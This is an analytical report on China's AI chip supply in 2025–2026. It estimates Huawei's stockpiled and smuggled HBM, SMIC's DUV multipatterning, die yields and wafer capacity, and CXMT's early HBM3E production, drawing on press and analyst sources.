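| Packaging yield | Huawei's share 70% | Huawei's share 80% | Huawei's share 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 36,000 | 150,000 | 264,000 |
| 80% | 150,000 | 280,000 | 410,000 |
| 90% | 264,000 | 410,000 | 556,000 |

An error of ten percentage points in either assumption changes the result by 130,000 chips, or almost half, because the remainder is a small difference between two large numbers. An error of one million stacks in the original 13 million would change the result by another 80,000 chips.

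At 80% packaging yield, Huawei would have needed about 58% of the stockpiled memory to build the chips that Epoch AI estimates it had made by the end of 2025. If its share was smaller, it must have made fewer chips, wasted less memory or had another source.

The amount of memory Huawei had left also depends on which chips it made. Bloomberg's sources implied that Huawei made only about 300,000 910Cs in 2025. If the other 310,000 that Epoch AI counted as 910Cs were 910Bs, each used half as much memory as a 910C, and Huawei would have had enough left for about 435,000 910Cs instead of 280,000. That would help explain Huawei's high shipments in the first half of 2026.

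Patel and colleagues were more pessimistic, and expected China to exhaust its foreign HBM by the end of 2025. The estimates may differ because they start counting withdrawals from the stockpile at different times. Epoch AI subtracts only the HBM used in chips made from late 2024 onwards. If all 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024 also used memory from the same 13 million stacks, and Huawei then made as many chips in 2025 as Patel and colleagues projected, it would have had enough left for fewer than 60,000 910Cs.

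### Smuggled memory

Under the December 2024 rule, exporters need a licence to send HBM to China on its own, but whether they need one for a package that combines HBM with a processor depends on the processor's speed. They can therefore ship restricted memory without a licence by packaging it with a slow enough processor.

Patel, Nishball and Xie described one such route in April 2025. CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's HBM distributor for Greater China, sold HBM2E to Faraday, a Taiwanese chip design company. Faraday had a packaging firm attach the memory to a cheap 16-nanometre die and shipped the result to China, where buyers could melt the solder and recover the memory. Patel, Nishball and Xie suspected that Faraday's supplier used weak, low-temperature solder to make this easier. Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei. Its president said nobody could recover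 HBM by desoldering it, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*.

Epoch AI uses these two companies' monthly revenue reports to estimate the volume of smuggled memory. It treats revenue above a normal baseline as income from smuggling, converts that income into memory at $15 a gigabyte, and assigns 80% of the memory to Huawei. Huawei's share would be enough for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 950DTs in 2026.

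In Epoch AI's account, the 2025 memory leaves enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips in 2026, which raises the number of 910Cs Huawei could make that year from 280,000 to 430,000. It does not add to Huawei's 2025 output because the number of chips made that year is already fixed.

If packaging yield is again 80%, 150,000 910Cs imply 30 million gigabytes of smuggled memory and $450 million of excess revenue. The 80,000 950DTs imply 12 million gigabytes and $180 million.

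Epoch AI is right to be cautious about this estimate. Revenue can rise for ordinary reasons, including higher memory prices. According to AI Frontiers, the cost of DRAM, the memory used to build HBM, rose 50% in the last quarter of 2025 alone. If CoAsia sold memory to Faraday, the same stacks could also be counted in both companies' revenue. But the method would miss any smuggler who does not publish accounts.

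Epoch AI also assumes the smuggled stacks were HBM3 or HBM3E, which the 950DT needs. But Patel, Nishball and Xie said CoAsia was shipping HBM2E, an older generation. If it was still shipping HBM2E in 2026, that memory could have gone into 910Cs but not into the 80,000 950DTs in the forecast.

The timing is also uncertain. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed the CoAsia and Faraday trade had stopped because revenue had returned to normal, but they acknowledged that other sources might exist. AI Frontiers repeated that judgement in February 2026.

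### Have the stocks run out?

The best evidence from late 2026 is a November report by the technology news site The Information, *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*. According to a summary of the report, Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026), Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. This suggests that Huawei does not have a comfortable stock of suitable HBM.

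A chip broker in Shenzhen said that a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The smuggling method closely resembles the one from 2025. One smuggler runs a chip design firm whose processors are too weak for data centres to want. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach the memory, and the packages go to Hong Kong as processors. Couriers carry them into the mainland in luggage and car boots, and workshops heat them until the memory comes off, which cracks or warps many stacks. If the report is accurate, Faraday's president was wrong that desoldering is impossible, but that doesn't prove Faraday was involved in smuggling.

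TechRadar cautions that the report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no figures for shipment volumes, seizures or failure rates. Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they follow export rules. The report is decent evidence that HBM is scarce and that people smuggle it, but it can't support an estimate of how much gets through.

The price is also an imperfect guide to the stockpile, because the broker was talking about HBM3E and the stockpile was largely HBM2E. Huawei could still have old stacks for the 910C while running short of the faster memory that its newer chips need. Memory has become more expensive worldwide, so the price would probably have risen somewhat even if China's stocks hadn't changed.

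Enforcement cases provide little evidence about Huawei's use of smuggled parts. *Operation Gatekeeper*, an American investigation described in the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, led to the seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. Taiwanese prosecutors charged executives from Nvidia, Supermicro and several local firms over 130 servers with B300 chips, according to the OECD's *Nvidia and Supermicro Executives Charged in AI Chip Smuggling Scheme to China* (2026). Both cases concern finished Nvidia products, which give Chinese buyers more computing power but don't add to Huawei's production. The lack of a comparable HBM case isn't strong evidence that the trade is small, since AI Frontiers describes the US export control agency as badly short of resources.

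Epoch AI models the HBM stockpile as running out during 2026, and the November report is consistent with that but doesn't confirm it. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to last until about June 2026, so those should be nearly gone too. They also expected SMIC to have enough capacity by then to replace the dies, so Huawei should find the Korean memory harder to replace than the dies.

### What a stockpile does to the elasticity

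A stockpile can make supply look responsive to price when it isn't. Suppose a company has enough memory for a million accelerators and no way to get more, and plans to make 500,000 in each of the next two years. The price rises 20%, so it makes 600,000 in the first year. Measured over that year, the supply elasticity is 1. But the company then has memory for only 400,000 in the second year, so the two-year total is unchanged and the elasticity over both years is zero.

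Huawei's recent growth also depended on stockpiled memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that its shipments rose 59% between 2024 and 2025, when CXMT had shipped very little HBM. Chinese firms had bought the memory in advance, and they can't repeat that purchase while the control is in force.

Higher prices can have a more lasting effect on smuggling. At $4,000 a stack, a smuggler can break a lot of memory and still make money. But a 950DT needs four stacks, so its memory would cost $16,000, or $20,000 once packaging failures are included. The $20,000 equals the entire price Epoch AI assumes for the finished chip. Customers would have to pay far more for the extra accelerators, or Huawei wouldn't make them. This may be why Huawei has asked customers to supply their own HBM.

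Without foreign HBM, Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 falls from 1.5 million chips to 990,000, three-quarters of them 950PRs, which have no HBM. That would still be more chips than Huawei made in 2025, but their combined computing power would equal only about 500,000 H100s. Patel and colleagues projected slightly more computing power for 2025, with 653,000 910Cs equivalent to 516,000 H100s.

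## How many working processor dies can SMIC make without EUV lithography?

Huawei's stock of TSMC dies should be nearly gone, so new Ascend chips now depend on what SMIC can make with DUV machines. If SMIC starts 20,000 wafers a month, it could make roughly 12 million working dies a year at the Ascend 950's die size, or 3.4 million of the larger dies used in the 910C. Both figures depend on an assumed yield. The number of wafers is also uncertain. One report from early 2026 put China's total below 20,000 advanced wafers a month, while other analysts thought SMIC alone had capacity for more than twice that.

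### How DUV prints lines finer than its limit

The closest spacing a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

smallest pitch = 2 × k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k covers everything else in the process, such as the light-sensitive coating. Physics keeps k above 0.25, and 0.28 is a good result in a working factory. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and reach an aperture of 1.35 by keeping a film of water between the lens and the wafer. That gives

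2 × 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 80 nanometres.

EUV light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres, so an EUV machine can print a pitch in the 30s in a single exposure.

A 7-nanometre-class chip needs lines much closer together than 80 nanometres. (The "7" is a generation name and doesn't match any particular measurement.) For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes on N+3. They measured a pitch of 32.5 nanometres in the lowest layer of wiring, 38 to 44 in the three layers above it, and 80 to 82 in the next three.

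Only the 80-nanometre layers are within reach of one DUV exposure. For the finer ones, SMIC has to multiply the lines after printing them. The transistors on N+3 have thin upright fins of silicon about 32 nanometres apart, and Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC starts with lines 128 nanometres apart and turns each one into four. Engineers call this self-aligned quadruple patterning, and it works like this:

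1. The DUV machine prints lines at a pitch of 128 nanometres, and an etching tool turns them into bars of a temporary material.
2. Another tool coats the bars and the gaps between them with a thin, even film.
3. A second etch cuts straight down. It clears the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing on both sides of each bar.
4. A chemical removes the bars. Each one leaves two thin walls behind, so the pitch is now 64 nanometres.
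5. The factory repeats steps 2 to 4, using the walls as the new bars, and the pitch falls to 32.
6. An etch transfers the pattern into the layer below. The lines are continuous at this point, so the DUV machine makes further exposures to mark where the circuit needs gaps.

Stopping after step 4 and skipping to step 6 is double patterning, which is enough for a pitch of about 40 nanometres.

Multiple patterning takes longer than a single exposure because each round of line multiplication adds deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection, and each set of gaps in the lines requires another pass through the lithography machine. For example, a factory whose machines can make a million exposures a month can process 25,000 wafers in that time if each needs 40 exposures, but only 20,000 if each needs 50.

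The extra steps also make errors more likely. A gap has to land on a line roughly half a pitch wide, about 16 nanometres here, so an exposure a few nanometres out of place can damage the neighbouring line or leave two wires connected. The film's thickness sets the width of the lines, so a slightly uneven film gives uneven wires. Ahmad and Wagner found widths alternating between about 21.5 and 24 nanometres in the lowest wiring layer, a pattern typical of quadruple patterning. Each added step also increases the chance that a stray particle will ruin a die.

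### What SMIC gets from N+2 and N+3

N+2 first appeared in 2023 in Huawei's Kirin 9000S. It is reputedly a close copy of TSMC's N7 process, according to Heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. N+3 is a denser version. Ahmad and Wagner found that SMIC had shrunk the basic logic cell by 9.5% in both height and width, which allows about 22% more transistors in the same area.

Ahmad and Wagner put the density of SMIC's N+3 process at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6. N6 uses EUV, so SMIC has matched the density of an EUV process without EUV. But it needed quadruple patterning in the lowest wiring layer, where TSMC uses double patterning, and several space-saving layout changes, including placing electrical contacts directly on top of the working part of the transistor. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that N+3 is still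 behind N6 in cost and maturity.

Power efficiency is worse than the density suggests. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work than the fastest core in the Kirin 9030 while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. That comparison exaggerates the gap between SMIC's and TSMC's manufacturing, because Apple uses newer TSMC processes than N6 and has better core designs. But even the main core of Apple's 2020 M1 chip is 57% faster than Huawei's at about the same power.

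Nvidia's best accelerators, its Rubin chips, use TSMC's N3P process rather than N6. N3P fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, so a chip with the same number of transistors needs about twice the area on SMIC's N+3.

TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* reaches a compatible conclusion from its own measurements of the Kirin 9030, and finds N+3 well short of the 5-nanometre processes that TSMC and Samsung sell. 3DTested quotes TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy as expecting significant yield problems because of the very fine wiring.

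### From defects to working dies

If defects land at random and any one of them ruins a die, the processor yield is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. Epoch AI assumes that SMIC gets a 70% yield on the Kirin 9020, a phone processor of 137 square millimetres, or 1.37 square centimetres. That implies

D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 ≈ 0.26 defects per square centimetre.

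The same defect density gives these yields for the dies in Huawei's accelerators:

- Ascend 950, 400 mm²: exp(−4.00 × 0.26) ≈ 35%
- Ascend 910C, 665 mm²: exp(−6.65 × 0.26) ≈ 18%

A larger die also means fewer dies on each wafer. For a wafer 300 millimetres across, the number of whole dies is approximately 70,686 ÷ A − 942 ÷ √(2A), with A now in square millimetres. The second term removes the incomplete dies around the edge. At 20,000 wafer starts per month, or 240,000 a year, the results are:

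| | Phone processor, 137 mm² | Ascend 950 die, 400 mm² | Ascend 910C die, 665 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dies per wafer | 459 | 143 | 80 |
| Processor yield | 70% | 35% | 18% |
| Working dies per wafer | 321 | 50 | 14 |
| Working dies per year | 77 million | 12.1 million | 3.4 million |
| Two-die chips per year | – | 6.1 million | 1.7 million |
| After 80% packaging yield | – | 4.8 million | 1.4 million |

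The 910C die is two-thirds larger than the 950 die, but a wafer yields only about 28% as many working ones.

SMIC's lower transistor density also reduces the number of working dies per wafer. A circuit that takes up 400 square millimetres on N+3 would fit into about 202 on TSMC's N3P. Even if TSMC's wafers had as many defects as SMIC's, the same calculation gives a 59% yield for the smaller dies, or about 179 working dies per wafer, three and a half times as many as SMIC gets.

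At an 18% yield, SMIC would get about 280,000 working dies of the 910C's size from 20,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues write that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to produce "millions of Ascend die per month". This is puzzling, because even two million dies would require 100 from each wafer, and a wafer has room for only 80 of that size, working or not.

They almost certainly meant millions per year. In the same article, they estimate that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them, and they expected that capacity to be several times 20,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware also read the figure as annual, describing it as several million chips. An annual figure is consistent with the formula, which gives 3.4 million.

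### How far to trust the formula

The 70% yield is an assumption, and small changes to it matter a lot for large dies. This table shows the calculation for the phone processor at other yields, again with 20,000 wafer starts per month and before packaging losses.

| Assumed phone-die yield | Defects per cm² | Yield, 400 mm² | Two-die 950s per year | Yield, 665 mm² | Two-die 910Cs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
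| 60% | 0.37 | 23% | 3.9 million | 8% | 0.8 million |
| 70% | 0.26 | 35% | 6.1 million | 18% | 1.7 million |
| 80% | 0.16 | 52% | 8.9 million | 34% | 3.2 million |

The formula counts every die with a defect as worthless, which is too pessimistic. An AI processor consists largely of identical cores, so the maker can switch off a defective core and still sell the die. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, about 37% of 400 mm² dies and 31% of 665 mm² dies have exactly one defect. If Huawei could rescue half of these (a share chosen only for illustration), the saleable yield would rise from 35% to 54% for the smaller die and from 18% to 33% for the larger one. The gain is proportionally greater for the 910C, which uses the larger die, because fewer of its dies are free of defects.

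Defects also tend to cluster. Several defects on the same die ruin only that die, so large dies do better than the simple formula predicts. A common formula that allows for moderate clustering, fitted to the same 70% phone-chip yield, gives yields of 41% for the 950 die and 26% for the 910C die.

A third problem is that the 35% yield for the Ascend 950 may instead be too high. The Kirin 9020 is an N+2 chip, but Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 950 on N+3, a newer process that needs more patterning steps and probably has more defects per square centimetre. The 35% yield therefore assumes that SMIC has already brought N+3 up to the standard of N+2. For much of 2026, the yield may be closer to 23%.

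### Yields that the press has reported

Several outlets have published yields for Chinese accelerators, usually citing anonymous sources. The last column shows the defect density each yield would imply if the die measured 665 square millimetres.

| Date | Source | What it covers | Yield | Implied defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Reuters, in TrendForce | Ascend 910C | about 20% | 0.24 |
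| Early 2024 | Financial Times, in TrendForce | Huawei's AI chips | 20% | 0.24 |
| February 2025 | Financial Times, in TrendForce | Huawei's latest AI chips | nearly 40% | 0.14 |
| No date given | Financial Times, in TrendForce | Huawei's target | 60% | 0.08 |
| December 2025 | Bloomberg, in TechRadar | Cambricon's Siyuan 590 and 690 | 20% | die size unknown |
| December 2025 | TrendForce | N+3 and N+4 processes | about 20% | die size unknown |

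The oldest figures fit the formula closely. The market research firm TrendForce relayed the 20% yield for the 910C in *Huawei Set to Mass-Produce Ascend 910C AI Chips by Early 2025* (2024), and the formula gives 18% for a die of that size. But three months later, according to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), the Financial Times put the yield at nearly 40%, up from 20% a year before, and said the Ascend line had become profitable for the first time.

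SMIC could have cut its defects by more than 40% over that year, or the Financial Times's sources may have counted partly defective dies that Huawei could sell. Even if the defect density had not improved, salvaging about three-quarters of the dies with a single defect would also have produced a saleable yield of 40%. It is also somewhat uncertain whether the dies they counted were SMIC's, since the Ascend processors that investigators examined contained TSMC dies.

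The 20% yield estimate for N+3 comes from TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025), which attributes the low yield to the number of patterning steps and describes N+2 as China's most stable advanced process. A yield for a whole process means little without a die size. If TrendForce meant a phone processor of 140 square millimetres, N+3 would have 1.15 defects per square centimetre and only about 1% of Ascend 950 dies would work. Making Huawei's planned 750,000 950PRs would then take nearly 87,000 wafers a month for a year, far more than the 60,000 a month that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have for all its advanced chips in 2026.

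Huawei is unlikely to have planned those shipments under such conditions. If the 20% refers to dies the size of the 950's, each wafer yields about 29 working dies, and 20,000 wafers a month would still be enough for 3.4 million chips a year before packaging losses.

For a similar reason, TechInsights judged in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) that N+3 was good enough for phones but not viable for data-centre chips, because their dies are so much larger. It added that China might continue with the process out of national pride even if it failed commercially. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (May 2026) considered how smaller dies and advanced packaging might offset the weakness of the process. Huawei has taken roughly this approach with the 950.

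SMIC's accounts give only weak evidence about its yields. Its gross margin fell from 22.0% to 19.2% in the last quarter of 2025. SMIC attributed the drop mainly to depreciation on new equipment, while the Chinese news site Sina blamed low yields on the 7-nanometre lines, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026). Both explanations are plausible, and SMIC was certainly adding a lot of equipment.

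### How many advanced wafers SMIC can start

Estimates of capacity differ by more than estimates of yield.

| Source and date | Wafers per month | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below |
| Financial Times, in TrendForce, August 2025 | Double the existing level in 2026 | SMIC's planned 7-nanometre capacity |
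| Nikkei, in TrendForce, February 2026 | Fewer than 20,000, with a target of 100,000 in one to two years | China's output of 7- and 5-nanometre-class chips |
| UBS, in Tom's Hardware, February 2026 | 30,000–50,000 in 2025 and 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026 | "Advanced" factories, including some 28- and 22-nanometre lines |
| Heise, 2026 | Several thousand by the end of 2026 | Hua Hong's 7-nanometre-class production |

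The low estimate comes from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) summarises Nikkei's report, in which some sources also mentioned a goal of another 500,000 wafers a month by 2030. The high estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published both the N+3 teardown and the article by Patel and colleagues. SemiAnalysis modelled SMIC as approaching 50,000 wafers a month in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*.

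Part of the difference may be that Nikkei describes output and SemiAnalysis describes capacity. A fully equipped line can run well below capacity while engineers are still fixing the process. But this would explain the whole gap only if more than half of SMIC's advanced capacity stood idle.

The UBS figures are ambiguous. Tom's Hardware treats the 30,000 to 50,000 wafers as China's existing capacity and infers that the 7-nanometre lines produce considerably fewer. But UBS, as quoted, calls these numbers "capacity expansion", which could mean wafers added in each year. On that reading, the two years add up to 80,000 to 110,000 wafers by the end of 2026, which would fit better with the target of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027 that UBS also mentions.

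SMIC's published capacity is a limited check on Patel and colleagues' figure of 60,000 300-millimetre wafers a month for 2026. Across all its processes, SMIC had capacity for the equivalent of 1.1 million 200-millimetre wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by TrendForce. That is about 490,000 300-millimetre wafers. Patel and colleagues' figure would be 12% of this total, which is believable for a company that mostly makes older kinds of chips.

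SMIC added capacity for about 50,000 of the larger wafers a month in 2025 and planned to add about 40,000 more in 2026. Raising its advanced capacity from 45,000 to 60,000 would use 15,000 of that 40,000. Financial Times sources cited by TrendForce said SMIC planned to double its advanced capacity in 2026. That would use more than the full 40,000 if SMIC started from 45,000, but not if it started from Nikkei's lower figure. The national target reported by Nikkei requires at least 80,000 more wafers a month, about two years of SMIC's entire expansion at the 2026 rate, so other factories would have to provide much of it.

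### Who gets the wafers

We can test these estimates against Epoch AI's forecast of 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 910Cs in 2026. Allowing for packages that fail, Huawei would need about 2.7 million working dies for the 950s and 1.1 million larger ones for the 910Cs. At the yields calculated above, that would take nearly 11,000 wafers a month. The 910Cs would use almost 60% of the wafers but make up only 29% of the chips, though Huawei could use any remaining TSMC dies for some of them.

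Huawei's phones sell in the tens of millions, according to Epoch AI. If 40 million of them a year used a SMIC processor the size of the Kirin 9020, they would need about 10,400 wafers a month, similar to what Ascends need. Phones and Ascends together would then use about 21,000, more than Nikkei's figure for the whole country. Other Chinese designers also ship accelerators, so Nikkei's number looks too low, unless SMIC's yields on phone dies are well above 70% or many of those accelerators contain foreign silicon.

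The yields show why SMIC has favoured phone processors over Ascend dies. After packaging losses, each saleable 910C uses two and a half working dies on average, and the same silicon would make about 57 phone processors. At Huawei's average 2025 price of about $9,200, a 910C brings in roughly $160 for each phone processor given up, and Huawei has to pay for eight stacks of HBM out of that revenue. A 950 uses only as much silicon as 16 phone processors, so at the same price it would bring in about $580 for each one given up. The smaller die makes moving wafers from phones to accelerators much more attractive, as long as N+3 yields hold up.

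Huawei has some freedom to make that switch. Patel and colleagues point out that TSMC can still make the phone processors that Oppo and Xiaomi design, so SMIC doesn't have to supply the whole Chinese phone industry. They also believe that Huawei obtained server processors and networking chips from TSMC through intermediaries. If TSMC stopped making those, Huawei would need SMIC wafers for them too.

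Orders from other AI chip designers are harder to delay. TrendForce lists Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin alongside Huawei as companies that rely on N+2 for their best products. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports that the number had grown to 15 by July 2026, and describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate problem than chip design.

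That differs from the view of Patel and colleagues, who expected SMIC to stop limiting Huawei's production by the end of 2025. Both views could be right, because Huawei could have enough dies for its memory supply while smaller firms such as Cambricon wait for wafers. In December 2025, TrendForce doubted that Cambricon could triple its output, given the competition for N+2 capacity. TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production* puts the yield of Cambricon's best chips at 20%. At that yield, each extra percentage point would increase output from the same wafers by 5%.

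At SMIC's results briefing in November 2026, co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said the company had shifted production toward Chinese customers because their demand was growing fastest (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, in the state newspaper Global Times). The AI-related products he named were power-management, specialty memory and controller chips. SMIC can make most of those on older lines, so his remarks are weak evidence about the supply of Ascend dies.

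### New factories and the tools to fill them

According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, because the government told it to. Hua Hong can reportedly make 7-nanometre-class chips already, and Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* forecasts several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. At 5,000 wafers a month and the same 35% yield, Hua Hong could make about 3 million Ascend 950 dies a year. A factory new to the process would start with a lower yield, so this is more of an upper limit for the first year.

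Huawei is also building its own factories. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues cited reporting that the combined output of these plants could exceed SMIC's during 2026. Nikkei's reporting from February 2026 suggests a much smaller output. Nikkei described PengXinWei, a company linked to Huawei, as a centre for research and pilot production. Pilot lines don't produce millions of dies. It described another linked company, Dongguan Guangmao, as still aiming to make chips below 10 nanometres.

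New factory buildings are useful only with a full set of tools. In early 2026, Zhao told analysts that SMIC had bought some key equipment in advance but might lack the machines needed to go with it, so part of that equipment might not form working production lines that year, Tom's Hardware reported. According to the August TrendForce report, he was reconsidering SMIC's expansion plans and might add tools to existing factories that had room. SMIC evidently has the space, which suggests that tools matter more than buildings for its next increase in capacity.

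Chinese factories depend on the Dutch company ASML for lithography. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV machine, can make 7-nanometre-class chips, and probably finer ones if cost doesn't matter. They said China could still import it, even for certain SMIC sites. The United States usually exempts Dutch and Japanese toolmakers from its own equipment rules on the understanding that their governments will adopt similar ones. Patel and colleagues found that these rules often came six months later or never, and that Chinese firms used the gap to order years' worth of equipment.

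Making accelerators uses up a stock of HBM, but an ASML scanner bought in 2024 can print wafers for many years. The scanner does need spare parts and servicing, and TrendForce names restrictions on parts as one reason SMIC has little room to expand. SMIC can replace some foreign equipment with Chinese tools, but TrendForce says the transition is making SMIC's production lines less stable, which is likely to reduce yield somewhat in the short run.

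Huawei set up a tool company, SiCarrier, to copy foreign equipment. SiCarrier had raised $2.8 billion by September 2025. Nikkei reported that the memory maker JHICC lets Chinese suppliers try out new tools and materials on a working production line. Progress in etching and deposition would help SMIC because multipatterning relies heavily on both. China's own advanced lithography machines will take longer, probably until after 2030.

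Until then, SMIC can make its chips denser only through more complex DUV patterning. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 process could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, similar to TSMC's N5, but would probably need quadruple patterning in one or two more wiring layers. They expect the step to N+4 to take longer and cost more than the step from N+2 to N+3. Epoch AI thinks Huawei will use N+4 for the Ascend 970 in late 2028.

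Whether N+4 would give Huawei more chips depends on how many defects it adds. The circuit in a 400 mm² die would shrink to about 329 mm². If defect density stayed the same, SMIC would get about 76 working dies from a wafer instead of 50. But if the additional patterning raised the density from 0.26 to about 0.38 defects per square centimetre, the yield loss would bring the count back to about 50, and each wafer would take longer to make.

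## How fast can China make its own HBM?

The best Ascends need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as SMIC's processor dies, and in 2026 China was just starting to make the kind they use. CXMT began producing that kind, fifth-generation HBM3E, in November, and perhaps a quarter of its output works. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to be starting production of 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. At a 25% yield, 30,000 wafers a month would provide enough memory for roughly 1.2 million Ascend 950DTs a year, but all of CXMT's customers would share that memory. At the 70% yield that SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, is thought to get, there would be enough for 3.3 million.

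### From memory wafer to finished stack

An HBM die is a DRAM die with a much wider connection to the outside. It is also big. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* puts an HBM3 die at three or four times the size of the DDR5 or LPDDR5 dies that go into computers and phones. The work runs roughly like this:

1. The memory factory prints the DRAM circuits on a wafer. Etching tools cut thousands of narrow holes into the silicon, and other tools line the holes and fill them with copper. The finished connections are called through-silicon vias, or TSVs.
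2. A tester checks each die and records which ones work.
3. The factory glues the wafer to a stiff carrier, because it is about to become too thin to support itself, and grinds the back away until only tens of microns remain.
4. A saw or laser cuts the wafer into dies. A machine picks out the good ones and stacks them on a base die, which passes data between the memory and the processor. Tiny solder bumps join each layer to the next.
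5. A second round of tests checks the whole stack before it goes to the packaging firm.

CXMT's HBM3E has about 3,000 TSVs in each of its eight layers, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026). If each TSV had a one-in-100,000 chance of failing, 97% of layers would have no failed TSVs, but only 79% of complete stacks, with 24,000 TSVs each, would have none. Memory makers include spare connections to make up for some of these failures.

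Stacking has the same problem. If each layer has an independent chance of going on without damage, then

stacking yield = (success rate per layer) ^ (number of layers)

At 95% per layer, an 8-high stack works 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of the time.

| Success rate per layer | 8-high stack | 12-high stack |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 28% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% |

A failed stack also wastes the good memory dies in it. At a 95% yield per layer, 34 of every 100 eight-die stacks fail, and the 272 dies in them had all passed their tests.

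These figures don't include memory dies that were faulty before stacking. Testing beforehand keeps most of them out, so the maker usually loses one die to a fault instead of eight. But tests miss some faults, and if 2% of the dies that pass are faulty, the 66% yield falls to 56%. The overall HBM yield, the share of printed memory dies that end up in a working stack, is the memory yield multiplied by the stacking yield.

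### CXMT's first HBM3E

CXMT got to this point later than it had hoped. Han and Li report in *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* that it gave Huawei and its partners samples of HBM3, the previous generation, made on a 16-nanometre process. CXMT planned to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* found that CXMT still hadn't placed orders for mass production.

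Later, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* was the first to report that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. This was risk production, in which a factory runs wafers before customers have approved the product. Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head were testing the memory with their processors and could use it in commercial products in 2027 if the tests went well, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

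*CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) summarises the first yield figures, which Reuters published on 28 October. Two people familiar with the matter said that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's output was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT had sent several Chinese chip designers samples of a standard design and of an update meant to improve yield. One of the sources expected limited production within two months. The article adds that CXMT's memory will probably cost more than comparable foreign products.

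CXMT seems to have kept to that schedule. Morgan Stanley reported on 5 December that production had begun in November at a yield of about 40%, according to 장 (2026), *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*. Two days earlier, the Japanese bank Nomura had put the yield after final testing at only about 25%.

The memory is also slower than its name suggests. One of Reuters' sources said it performed closer to SK Hynix's HBM3 than to its HBM3E. The HBM3 standard allows up to 819 gigabytes a second per stack, while HBM3E can reach about 1,200. Huawei lists the 950DT, which has four stacks, at 4 terabytes a second, or about 1,000 gigabytes a second per stack. To reach that, CXMT's memory would have to be somewhat faster than HBM3. Otherwise Huawei would have to accept a slower chip, with 3.3 terabytes a second if the stacks ran at the HBM3 limit.

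Low yields are normal at this stage. 장 relays a Chinese report that Samsung and SK Hynix had yields of only 10% to 20% when they began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024, though neither company publishes its yields. If that is right, they took about two years to reach the roughly 70% that the industry now credits them with. Some people in the Chinese industry expect CXMT to reach 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027. That forecast looks optimistic, because CXMT would have to make most of the same improvement in about half a year, with less experience and a more restricted choice of tools.

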